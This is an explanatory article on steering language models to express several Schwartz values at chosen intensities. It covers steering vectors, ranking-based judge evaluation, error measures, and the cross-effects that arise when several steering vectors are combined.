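# Controlling several values at set strengths in language model output

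## What it means to control several values at once

Controlling several values at once means getting a language model to write text that expresses each value at a chosen strength. A value here is a principle that a text can support or oppose, such as benevolence or security. Values are one kind of concept, and a concept is any property of text that can increase or decrease, such as humour or formality. Most techniques for changing what a model expresses started by controlling one concept at a time, and they often miss the chosen strengths when combined.

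Suppose a person asks a model whether to accept a job abroad and wants the advice to give strong weight to family, moderate weight to ambition and little weight to tradition. The advice should then rest mainly on the interests of a partner, parents or children. Career advancement should matter enough to settle a close call, but not enough to outweigh serious harm to the family. Tradition should hardly come up. Giving tradition little weight doesn't mean opposing it, so an answer that mocks the idea of living near one's parents fails the request as much as one that preaches it.

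Intensity is how strongly a text expresses one concept, measured on a stated scale. On a scale from 0 (no trace of the concept) to 4 (as much as possible), the request might set family at 4, ambition at 2 and tradition at 1. The target vector is this list of numbers.

### How a model produces text, and where a control can act

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1 (*Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, 2026). The software uses those probabilities to pick a token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next token. In an example from *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), the text so far ends with "process of knowledge", and the model adds "acquisition",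 a comma, "justification", another comma, "and", and "understanding", each in a separate step.

How strongly a piece of advice emphasizes family is a property of the whole text. It builds up over hundreds of token choices, and no single choice determines it, so a control method has to shift many of them slightly so that the overall emphasis matches the intended strength.

The model turns incoming text into probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) defines the hidden state as the list that leaves a given layer while the model processes a given token, so every token has its own hidden state at every layer. Interpretability researchers have found that many broad properties of the output, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, correspond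 roughly to directions in the space of hidden states. Shifting the hidden state along one of these directions changes the matching property of the output. A steering vector is a direction used in this way.

The standard way to compute one is a difference of means. For benevolence, a researcher collects questions with two answers each, one that argues from care for other people and one that does not. The model processes all the answers, and at a chosen layer the researcher averages the hidden states over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers in each group. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the vector:

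*v* = (average hidden state, answers with the value) − (average hidden state, answers without it)

While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of *v* to the hidden state *h* at that layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* is the steering coefficient. A larger *α* pushes harder, and a negative one pushes the other way.

An early version of the technique, in *Activation Addition* by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, took the difference from a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged the differences from hundreds of varied pairs, which removes much of the noise in any one pair, and added the vector at every token position after the prompt. For *Steering Geometry* (2026), Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues built about 26,000 examples, each with a question, a value, an answer that supports the value and an answer that is neutral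 towards it. Their vectors therefore point from neutrality to support. A vector built from supportive and hostile answers would have a different length, so the same coefficient would correspond to a different amount of steering.

The formula does not specify how strongly a given coefficient will express a value, so *α* = 2 does not necessarily mean moderate ambition. Researchers have to measure that relation for each value and each model, and it does not stay regular. Adding a vector changes the size of the hidden state as well as its direction, and Chen and colleagues point out that a large coefficient can push the state outside the range that later layers were trained on. On one nine-billion-parameter model, Abootorabi and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at coefficients between 15 and 20 and fell beyond that. Real arguments often appeal to several values at once, so a vector for benevolence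 also contains traces of whatever else the benevolent answers had in common, and two vectors added together can counteract each other.

Steering does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned during pre-training by predicting the next token across a large body of text. Fine-tuning changes them by continuing training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so the new behaviour persists without an added vector or instruction. It can also change behaviours unintentionally, a risk that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raises in discussing personality traits.

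Some fine-tuning uses a reward model instead of worked examples. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes this as a separate model that learns from outputs people have ranked and then gives any text a single score. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training usually aims to make the reward as large as possible, which works well for a quality people always want more of. But if a person asks for moderate ambition, a reward for ambition keeps rising past that level, so somebody has to specify separately where to stop.

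A control can act in any of four places. A prompt can state the wanted values and their strengths. During decoding, when the software picks each token, a second scorer can favour tokens that lead towards the wanted concepts. Steering vectors change the hidden states while the model runs. Fine-tuning changes the weights beforehand.

### Schwartz's circle of values

A target vector needs values that are defined more precisely than "family" or "ambition". Researchers usually take these definitions from psychology, especially from the theory of basic human values that Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) call it the most widely adopted framework of its kind. Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance from person to person, and guide the life of a person or group. Questionnaires based on the theory produce a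 value profile, which records how much each value matters to someone.

The original theory arranges ten values in a circle. The table lists them in order around it, so the last value is also a neighbour of the first. The right-hand column shows how *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later split them.

| Value | What it aims at | Narrower values in the 2012 version |
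|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (on the border with security) |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
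| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Keeping inherited customs and beliefs | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The theory's main claim is that behaviour that expresses one value is likely to express its neighbours on the circle too, and likely to block the values on the opposite side (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014, *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*). The values form two broad oppositions. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement, power) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to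 each of openness and self-enhancement.

The job request fits this map awkwardly. Family corresponds mostly to benevolence and ambition to achievement, and the person wants a good deal of both even though they lie on opposite sides of the circle. The person also wants tradition low, which means separating it from benevolence, the value next to it. The word "family" is also ambiguous, because the 2012 definition of tradition includes family traditions, and an older questionnaire item on keeping loved ones safe measured mainly security and only partly benevolence. Whoever turns the request into numbers has to decide which of these values the person meant.

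Schwartz compared the circle to the continuum of colours and called his own division of it arbitrary, which is why several versions are in use. The 2012 paper divided the same circle into 19 values. Work on language models often uses 20, adding an "objectivity" value for truth and an unbiased view of the world, which Abootorabi and colleagues place between tolerance and self-direction of thought. The choice of version affects what a study controls. Advice to stay near an ailing father and advice to keep a promise to a friend both count as benevolence in the ten-value version, but the longer lists count the first as caring and the second as dependability. Similarly, two studies that both report control of "universalism" may have changed different things if they used different versions.

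The evidence for the theory in people is broad but has some weaknesses. Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries and found that the values were statistically distinguishable and largely followed the predicted order. However, they used convenience samples, and about two thirds of the participants were university students. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that researchers have since tested the theory in more than 80 countries, and notes inconsistent results from Chinese samples. The circle is also only a rough guide to how strongly values conflict. Distances between values need not be equal, so the value drawn directly opposite another is not always the one that conflicts with it most.

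A theory of human motives may not carry over to text that a model writes. People pursue competing values through different acts at different times, and i2Insights' *Understanding values* stresses that they do not do so in a single act. A piece of advice is fairly close to a single act. It has more room than most acts because it can discuss the parents in one paragraph and the promotion in another, but it still has to recommend going, staying or some compromise. The theory gives reason to expect such a request to be difficult, but little reason to call it impossible.

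Abootorabi and colleagues tested the circle inside the models by comparing the similarities among steering vectors for 20 values with the similarities it predicts. For difference-of-means vectors from the basic version of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, the rank correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order and 0 no relation. It fell to 0.24 in the version tuned to follow instructions, which is the kind most people use. The circle therefore gives a fair first guess about which combinations will be hard, but it is a poor substitute for measuring them.

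Moral Foundations Theory, the other framework common in this work, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later addition, liberty. It does not arrange them in a circle.

### Raising values and holding them at set strengths

People speak of "controlling" values in a model when they mean any of three tasks, and success at one says little about the others.

The simplest kind of control is raising one concept, which succeeds if the output shows more of that concept than the untouched model's output does. Much of the steering literature measures this. For example, Abootorabi and colleagues report that difference-of-means vectors increased how often the basic Qwen model chose the value-supporting answer out of two by 11.7 percentage points. The effect is real, but the figure doesn't measure how strongly a freely written answer would express the value, or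 what happened to the other 19 values.

Raising several concepts together means increasing each one, while controlling them may also mean holding some steady or lowering them. The person with the job offer abroad asked for advice that scores 4 for family, 2 for ambition and 1 for tradition. Suppose the untouched model's advice scores 2 on each, and some method raises the scores to 4, 4 and 3. For qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, an increase in every score would be a success. Here, though, ambition was already at its target and is now too high, and tradition has moved further above its target. An increase in every score is therefore not evidence that a user could have chosen less of one value.

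Holding several concepts at requested strengths is the subject here. Kim and colleagues give it a compact definition. The model receives a query *x* together with a list of pairs (*a*₁, *λ*₁), …, (*a*ₖ, *λ*ₖ), each naming a value and an intensity, and writes a response *y*. The model counts as steerable if the measured intensity *I* of every value in the response comes out close to the request:

*I*(*y* | *x*, *aᵢ*) ≈ *λᵢ* for all *i*

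The words "for all" mean that a response must match the target strength of every value. A response that matches the target for family exactly but misses the one for ambition by two points has failed. Meeting every target sometimes requires lowering a value or leaving it unchanged.

The number of possible targets also grows quickly as values are added. With five levels per value, three values allow 125 target vectors and the full set of 19 allows about 19 trillion. Nobody can build or test a separate control for each, so any practical method has to combine parts that it learned from far fewer cases.

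The same task arises with concepts unrelated to morality. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) consider a user who wants a text to be slightly funnier while staying moderately persuasive. They define control of two concepts by giving each its own level from 0 to 4. With good control, humour should match its requested level whatever level of persuasiveness the user picks. They chose pairs such as clarity and politeness, which ought to be independent, unlike benevolence and achievement. Even so, prompts that set one concept well often did worse once a level for a second concept was added.

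## Stating the target and measuring whether an output meets it

The target vector for advice on the job abroad set a number from 0 to 4 for each value, but people more often speak in percentages. Someone who shows a model the first chapter of a novel might ask for feedback that is "60% kindness, 40% candour", which can mean four different things. A response that satisfies one meaning can fail another, so a developer has to choose a meaning before measuring the response.

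### Four meanings of "60% kindness, 40% candour"

Let *k* and *c* stand for the strength of kindness and candour in a response, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

The percentages may be intensities. Each one then marks a point on its own scale, and 60% of the way up a ten-point scale is 6:

*k* = 6 and *c* = 4

Intensities don't have to add up to 100%. Feedback can be very gentle and very frank at once, so "90% kindness, 80% candour" would be a sensible request too.

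The percentages may instead express an order of priority:

*k* > *c*

If the target only ranks kindness above candour, 51/49 and 90/10 are the same request. In a stricter version, the kinder draft is always better, and candour matters only when drafts are equally kind.

A third possibility is that they are shares of everything the response expresses:

*k* / (*k* + *c*) = 0.6

This fixes the proportion but not the total. A few mild lines and a long, heartfelt letter could both satisfy it.

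Finally, they may be preference weights, non-negative numbers that sum to one and say how much each reward counts in a trade-off. If *R*₁(*y*) is a reward model's score for the kindness of a response *y*, and *R*₂(*y*) its score for candour, the request means:

choose the *y* with the largest 0.6 · *R*₁(*y*) + 0.4 · *R*₂(*y*)

The table applies all four meanings to four possible drafts. To keep the example simple, the rewards equal the scores for kindness and candour.

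| Draft | Kindness | Candour | Intensities of 6 and 4? | Kindness ahead? | Share of kindness | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | Yes | Yes | 60% | 5.2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | No | Yes | 60% | 2.6 |
| C | 9 | 3 | No | Yes | 75% | 6.6 |
| D | 7 | 8 | No | No | 47% | 7.4 |

Draft A meets the request in the first three senses but ranks third on weighted reward. Draft D ranks first, although it is more candid than kind. A weighted sum rises whenever either quality increases, so a draft that is high on both scores higher than one that has the requested mixture.

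The result also depends on each reward's scale. If the candour reward ran from 0 to 100, draft D would get 0.4 × 80 = 32 points for candour and 4.2 for kindness, so candour would count for more even though its weight is 0.4 and kindness has a weight of 0.6.

Published work uses all four meanings. Kim and colleagues request intensities. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) compares responses with a person's value profile by both order and shares. Training on several rewards usually uses preference weights.

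### One response or the average of many

A target can apply to each response or to the average across responses. Suppose the target for feedback on ten writers' chapters is 6 for kindness and 4 for candour. Six writers get only praise, which scores 10 for kindness and 0 for candour, and the other four get only criticism, which scores the reverse. The averages meet the target, but no writer received the requested mixture.

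Someone who wants advice needs the response they read to meet the target. Kim and colleagues' definition of steerability with intensity fits this need because it applies to each individual response.

Other tasks, such as simulating a population, suit a target for many responses together. Kim and colleagues distinguish steerable pluralism, in which a model follows a specified perspective, from distributional pluralism, in which the spread of its answers matches the spread of views in a group. If six people in ten care only about kindness and the rest only about candour, a good simulation should give both kinds of answer in those proportions. Ten identical answers, each scoring 6 for kindness and 4 for candour, would match the group's averages but wouldn't represent anyone in it.

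The definition leaves open how close an output must be to the target. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, based the tolerance on the wording of the request. They asked models to make texts "slightly" more formal, more formal, or "much" more formal, and did the same for other attributes. Before computing errors, they sorted both the requested and the achieved changes into ranges matching these wordings, with cuts at 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that makes a change of 0.15 when the researchers intended 0.1 therefore incurs no error, because both changes count as "slightly".

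Kim and colleagues request one of four levels for each value, from −2 ("strongly rejects") to +2 ("strongly values"), and report the results mainly as a steering gain:

Δ = score of the steered response − score of the default response

A gain measures how much a score changed, and no single score corresponds to the level +2. A large gain is therefore good evidence that the model responded to the request, but weaker evidence that it reached the requested strength.

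### Scoring a response by ranking it

Some attributes can be measured with a formula. Chang and colleagues measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length this way, so that any error they found would come from the model under test rather than the measuring tool. Nobody has such a formula for a value like benevolence, so researchers mostly use a judge model, which is a language model that scores or ranks another model's outputs.

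The direct approach is to give the judge a definition of the value and ask for a rating, for example from −10 (strongly opposes) to 10 (strongly supports). Kim and colleagues found that models disagree widely about how many points a text deserves but agree much more about which of two texts supports a value more strongly, so they built VALUEFLOW's evaluator on comparisons.

The measurement needs a stock of reference texts with known scores. For each of 32 values, the researchers collected up to 10,000 short texts from existing datasets, with roughly equal numbers for and against the value. Language models compared the texts in pairs, with about 30 comparisons starting from each text, and a statistical model turned the results into scores. A panel of seven models then checked whether the scores were plausible. When at least two models judged a score implausible, people reviewed the text, and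 the final score was the average of the computed and human scores. On the benevolence scale, a text about rescuing people from concentration camps scores 8.5, and one about not helping an old lady up scores −7.5.

To score a new response for one value, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. The software picks five reference texts from different bands of the scale, so that they range from strong opposition to strong support.
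2. The judge, Gemma-3-27B, ranks the response and the five reference texts from most supportive to most opposing.
3. The software repeats this with newly sampled reference texts until it has three rankings.
4. A Plackett-Luce model finds the strength of the response that best explains the three rankings, while the reference texts keep their known scores.
5. The software converts that strength into a score from −10 to 10.

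The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. Each text *i* has a hidden strength *θᵢ*, and its chance of taking first place is proportional to exp(*θᵢ*). The winner then drops out, and the same rule decides second place among the texts that remain, and so on down. For a ranking of *n* texts, where *θ*₁ now stands for the strength of the text in first place, *θ*₂ for the one in second place and so on, the probability is:

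*P* = ∏ⱼ exp(*θⱼ*) / [exp(*θⱼ*) + exp(*θⱼ*₊₁) + … + exp(*θₙ*)]

Take only two reference texts, with strengths 1 and −1, and suppose the judge places the response between them. If the response has strength *u*, the probability of that ranking is:

*P* = e¹ / (e¹ + eᵘ + e⁻¹) × eᵘ / (eᵘ + e⁻¹)

The probability is largest when *u* is about 0.06, almost halfway between the two references. If the judge had put the response first, the probability would keep rising as *u* grew, and there would be no best estimate. The evaluator therefore caps the score at that of the most supportive reference text in the response's rankings. If that text has a score of 8, a response that ranks above it every time also gets 8, however much more supportive it is.

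In Kim and colleagues' tests, scores from only three rankings were within one point of those from a much larger set of comparisons, on a scale that spans 20 points.

A further test compared ranking with direct rating on 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value, using several models as judges. The last two rows of the table use human labels from ValueNet, an existing dataset.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
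|---|---|---|
| Variance among judges' scores for the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Gap between the highest and lowest judge, in points | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Sign flips (judges disagree on whether the score is positive or negative) | 48% | 29% |
| Change in score when the prompt is reworded, in points | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts is more supportive | 77.4% | 84.2% |

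A variance of 12.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and a variance of 2.1 to about 1.4. With direct ratings, a developer could often turn a failure into a success by switching judges. Ranking makes this much harder, but a sign-flip rate of 29% is still high. Many of the texts whose sign flips probably score near zero, where a small difference changes the sign. A request for weak support of a value also sets a target near zero.

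Part of the improvement may come from the reference texts fixing the scale rather than from better judgement. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that comparing papers brought results closer to human scores than rating them one by one, but that this advantage disappeared after recalibration. The comparisons had placed scores better on the scale without ordering the papers better. A better-fixed scale can't fully explain VALUEFLOW's improvement, because the rise from 77.4% to 84.2% concerns only order.

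*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges comparing two texts are influenced by which one comes first, and that length and tone sway them more than when they score texts one at a time. Ranking a whole list makes the position effect worse. When Labroo and colleagues asked two models to rank five texts for humour at once, the text shown first came last in 39% of one model's rankings and 67% of the other's, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The researchers switched to pairs, showed each pair in both orders and averaged the two verdicts.

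Position bias matters for VALUEFLOW because its judge ranks six texts at a time. Kim and colleagues chose Gemma-3-27B as the judge because it picked the left and right texts about equally often when comparing pairs in shuffled order. That test does not measure how evenly the model treats six positions.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes agreement between judges from the consistency of one judge. A judge can reverse its own verdict when it compares the same pair again under the same settings, and a developer who scores each response only once cannot detect this.

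### Each value has its own scale

Kim and colleagues fit the Plackett-Luce model separately for each value. The judge compares two texts for benevolence, or two texts for achievement, but never weighs the benevolence of one against the achievement of the other. The researchers then stretch each set of strengths to fit the range from −10 to 10. They compute how many standard deviations a text lies from the average of its pool, call that number *z*, and set:

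score = 10 · *z* / (largest absolute *z* in the pool)

The most extreme text in each pool therefore determines the size of a point. Suppose the most extreme benevolence text lies 4 standard deviations from the average, and the most extreme achievement text only 2. Two texts that are each one standard deviation above their pool's average then get different scores, 2.5 for benevolence and 5 for achievement.

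Ratios between scores have no meaning, whether the scores are for different values or the same one, because zero marks the average of the pool rather than the absence of the value. A score of 6 is not twice as strong as a 3, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

Because of this, few everyday meanings of "weight" fit these scores. They can still be read as intensities, since "kindness 6, candour 4" gives a point on each of two scales without comparing them. Reading them as an order of priority requires someone to decide whether 6 for kindness is more than 4 for candour. Reading them as shares also requires a true zero, and it fails when a score is negative, since a response at 6 for kindness and −2 for candour would be 150% kindness. Reading them as preference weights requires knowing how many points of candour are worth one point of kindness, which the scores don't show.

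Researchers have to make scales comparable by convention. Chang and colleagues scored 8,303 news articles, social media posts, novel extracts and plot summaries on each attribute, then mapped the middle 95% of the scores onto a scale from 0 to 1. A step of 0.1 is a tenth of the usual range for every attribute, but only relative to that collection. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use one judge model to rate all 19 Schwartz values from 1 to 6 with the same verbal labels. Shared labels make comparison more reasonable, but they don't guarantee that a 5 for caring and a 5 for dominance reflect equal emphasis.

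### Three ways to measure a miss

A researcher still needs a number for how far a response's scores are from the target. The advice on the job abroad had a target of 4 for family, 2 for ambition and 1 for tradition. Suppose the scales are comparable and a response scores 4, 3.8 and 3.6. The three values are in the right order, but the response stresses all of them almost as strongly as it can.

Spearman correlation looks only at order. It ranks the values in the target and in the response, takes the difference *dᵢ* between the two ranks of each value, and combines them. Without ties, the formula for *n* values is:

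*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*dᵢ*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

The value of *ρ* ranges from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. Every rank matches here, so *ρ* = 1, even though the response barely follows the request.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares shares. Dividing each score by its total turns the target into 57%, 29% and 14%, and the response into 35%, 33% and 32%. If *pᵢ* is the share of a value in the target, *qᵢ* its share in the response and *mᵢ* the average of the two, the divergence is:

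JSD = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

The measure is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the example it is 0.045, which is above 0 because the response flattened the differences, but small enough to look reassuring.

Distance to target uses the strengths themselves:

distance = √[(4 − 4)² + (2 − 3.8)² + (1 − 3.6)²] = √10 ≈ 3.16

The largest possible distance from this target is 5.39, so the response misses it by a large amount. Two more responses show how much the measures can differ.

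| Response (family, ambition, tradition) | Spearman (best: 1) | Jensen-Shannon (best: 0) | Distance (best: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything strong: 4, 3.8, 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.045 | 3.16 |
| Everything at half strength: 2, 1, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.29 |
| Close, with the last two swapped: 4, 1.4, 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.85 |

The last response comes nearest to the requested strengths but gets the worst Spearman correlation. The half-strength response gets a perfect score on two of the three measures, although it gives family only half the emphasis the person wanted. Distance is the right measure when the person requests specific strengths. Someone who only cares which value comes first has reason to prefer Spearman correlation.

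Poole and Jahanbakhsh report Jensen-Shannon divergence alongside Spearman correlation because a response can rank values correctly even when the differences between them are far too small. They also report top-*k* overlap, which is the number of values in both the person's top *k* and the response's top *k*, divided by the number in either. All their alignment measures cover only the values that a classifier marks as relevant to the scenario, so they don't detect when advice about a promotion also drifts towards an irrelevant value.

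Labroo and colleagues use Spearman correlation differently. They request one concept at each level from 0 to 4 and correlate the requested order of the five texts with the judged order. Texts with humour strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give a perfect correlation even though none of them is funny.

Divergences from different studies are hard to compare because the result depends on the base of the logarithm and on the rule that turns scores into shares. Some software returns the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.21 in the first example instead of 0.045.

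Distance has a further use when the scores of the starting text are known. Chang and colleagues split the miss into miscalibration, which is too much or too little change in the requested direction, and side effects, which are changes at right angles to it. Write *z*₀ for the starting scores, *z*\* for the target and *ẑ* for the result:

miscalibration = (length of the part of *z*\* − *ẑ* along the requested change) / (length of *z*\* − *z*₀)

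side effects = (length of the part of *ẑ* − *z*₀ at right angles to the requested change) / (length of *ẑ* − *z*₀)

If the untouched advice scored 2 on every value, the person asked for a change of +2, 0 and −1. The response that stressed everything changed by +2, +1.8 and +1.6. Its miscalibration is 0.52 because it covered about half of the requested change. Its side-effect score is 0.94, where 1 would mean no movement in the requested direction. A control that was merely too weak would show high miscalibration and almost no side effects.

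For multiple responses, Chang and colleagues compute a distance for each response and then average the distances. For the ten writers, this gives an error of 6.8, while averaging the scores before computing the distance gives an error of 0. They also spread their tests evenly over possible targets. People often ask for a text to be more formal and longer but rarely for it to be more formal and shorter, so a test drawn from ordinary chats could miss a model that fails at the rarer request.

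### How far judges agree with people

The judge's errors carry over into all of these calculations. Kim and colleagues checked their judge against 25 people, who gave 2,000 ratings and 1,500 comparative judgements. VALUEFLOW's reference scores differed from the human ratings by an average of 1.4 points on the 20-point scale. Direct ratings by four language models were off by 2.1 to 4.2 points.

People's choices between two texts matched VALUEFLOW's scores in 85.3% of pairs. The two texts' scores differed by an average of 2.8 points in pairs where people disagreed with the scores, compared with 6.4 points where they agreed. When people sorted texts into six ordered bands, the evaluator's band matched theirs 60.8% of the time and was within one band of theirs 86.7% of the time.

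These results support using the evaluator to tell strong support from weak support, but not to make finer distinctions. Requests for 60% and 65% differ by only one point on a 20-point scale, which is less than the evaluator's average disagreement with a person.

Longer advice that weighs several values is harder to score than a short reference text. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to read ten pieces of advice each and rate six values in every piece from 1 to 6. Across 3,060 pairs of human and judge ratings, the correlation was 0.48, so a straight-line prediction from the judge's ratings would explain about 23% of the variation in the human ones. Correlation doesn't measure how far apart the ratings are, and a judge that rated every text two points too high could still correlate perfectly with people. The 0.48 therefore can't be compared directly with VALUEFLOW's 1.4 points.

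Ratings from the same study show that clear differences in emphasis can almost vanish when converted to shares of a total. In advice written for particular values, people rated the targeted values 4.62 on average and the values that the classifier had marked as irrelevant 3.24, on a scale where 1 meant no emphasis and 3 meant "a little emphasis". With two targeted values at 4.62, one other relevant value at 4.00 and three irrelevant ones at 3.24, each targeted value gets 20% of the total and each irrelevant one gets 14%.

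A judge's error can also vary with the method under test. A response may match every target and still be poor advice, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh had another judge rate the quality of its reasoning from 1 to 5. The judge's average was 0.13 points below that of human readers for the unmodified model, and 0.47 points below for a model with both fine-tuning and value prompts. Relying on the judge alone would have overstated how much the stronger method reduced reasoning quality.

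Labroo and colleagues ran a much smaller check, in which three people each reviewed the judge's rankings for six concepts. Their agreement came to 14 out of a possible 18 points. This result is encouraging, but the check was too small to show whether the judge is equally good at assessing humour and clarity.

Human judgments are an inconsistent standard for measuring values in text. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in 1,000 short Russian texts. Two annotators working independently chose the same value 62.4% of the time. Agreement on social media posts is much lower. *Whose Values?* (2025) reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.20 between two raters of the same post, and 0.26 between one rater and the average of the others.

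A judge model can come closer to the average human rating than a single person does. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compared a language model's labels with the average of human ratings on 4,503 posts. The model's root mean squared error was 1.45, while individual annotators differed from the average of the others by 1.74.

The person asking for advice may not see what the average reader sees, though. *Whose Values?* found that for 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and personal security, how strongly raters held the value themselves helped predict whether they would find it in a post. An ambitious person may therefore find more or less ambition in the advice than the judge measured, even if the judge matches the average reader exactly.

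## Why controls built for one value miss when several are combined

A steering vector can reach its target every time a researcher uses it alone and still miss when other vectors join it. Part of the reason is arithmetic. The obvious way to combine steering vectors is to add them all to the hidden state at once:

*h*′ = *h* + Σₖ *αₖvₖ*

Here *vₖ* is the vector for concept *k*, and *αₖ* is its steering coefficient.

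### How each coefficient moves every concept

Someone who builds a control for concept *i* wants to know how far the hidden state moves along that concept's own direction. A dot product measures this. It multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the same answer as multiplying the two lengths by the cosine of the angle between them. Taking the dot product of the whole shift with *vᵢ*, and dividing by the length of *vᵢ*, gives:

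movement along *i* = *αᵢ*‖*vᵢ*‖ + Σₖ≠ᵢ *αₖ*‖*vₖ*‖ cos *θᵢₖ*

The bars stand for length, and *θᵢₖ* is the angle between the vectors for *i* and *k*. The first term comes from the concept's own control, and it is the only term present when a researcher calibrates that control alone. The remaining sum is the cross-effect, the change in this concept caused by controls meant for others. It is zero only if each of those controls has a coefficient of zero or a vector at right angles to *vᵢ*, where the cosine is 0, or if the terms happen to cancel. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering towards positive sentiment also made models refuse fewer harmful requests.

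The directions that represent a model's concepts can't all be at right angles to each other. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. Only two directions can be at right angles there, so changing one concept always changes another. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but text has even more distinguishable properties.

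The formula describes the hidden state, but a change there doesn't always produce the expected change in the text. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports vectors that correctly detect a concept but weaken it in the output when the software adds them, even though the dot product rises. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many separate features. It found that steering with one feature measurably changed many unrelated concepts, although correlations had given little sign of interference. Dot products can give reason to suspect a cross-effect, but its size has to be measured in the outputs.

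### A request for 2:1 that comes out as 7:1

An invented example shows how much damage modest cross-effects can do. Its controls could be steering vectors, instructions or anything else that changes the output.

| | Change in concept A | Change in concept B |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of control A | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| One unit of control B | −0.6 | +1.0 |

The target is to raise A by 3.0 and B by 1.5. A developer who tests each control alone, and watches only the concept it is meant for, will set A's coefficient to 3.0 / 2.0 = 1.5 and B's to 1.5 / 1.0 = 1.5. With both controls on, the changes are:

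A: 1.5 × 2.0 − 1.5 × 0.6 = +2.1

B: 1.5 × 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.8 = +0.3

The developer asked for twice as much of A as of B and got seven times as much. Concept A reaches 70% of its target and B only 20%. B falls further short because the strong push on A takes 1.2 away from a request of only 1.5. In general, a concept requested in a small amount is the easiest to wipe out.

Increasing both coefficients by the same factor doesn't help. Doubling them gives +4.2 and +0.6, which is still 7:1. This result would pass a looser test that only checked whether both concepts increased. Other coefficients can hit the target, but finding them requires all four numbers in the table, and testing each control only on its own concept gives just two.

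### Unequal lengths and shared directions

Real steering vectors differ in length and angle, the two quantities in the formula. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured both in *ORBIT* before proposing to replace the sum with a single rotation of the hidden state.

One study compared the lengths of steering vectors for character traits such as humour, empathy and sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. At layer 7, the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so equal coefficients would push the model almost three times as hard toward one trait as toward another. The ratio was smaller in deeper layers (1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21). The trait with the longest vector also changed from layer to layer.

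Scaling every vector to the same length removes this imbalance in the hidden state, but vectors of equal length may not change the text equally. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that the size of the gap between positive and negative examples explained 0.2% of the variation in steering success. A developer therefore can't work out the right coefficients from the vectors' lengths.

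For angles, Ghasemi and colleagues used vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of the same model. The cosines ranged from −0.45, between concise and expert, to 0.46, between casual and empathetic. Suppose a developer scales the vectors to length 1 and asks for twice as much of the first tone as of the second:

| Pair | Movement along the first | Movement along the second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
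| Concise and expert (cosine −0.45) | 2 − 0.45 = 1.55 | 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 | 15.5 : 1 |
| Right angles (cosine 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 : 1 |
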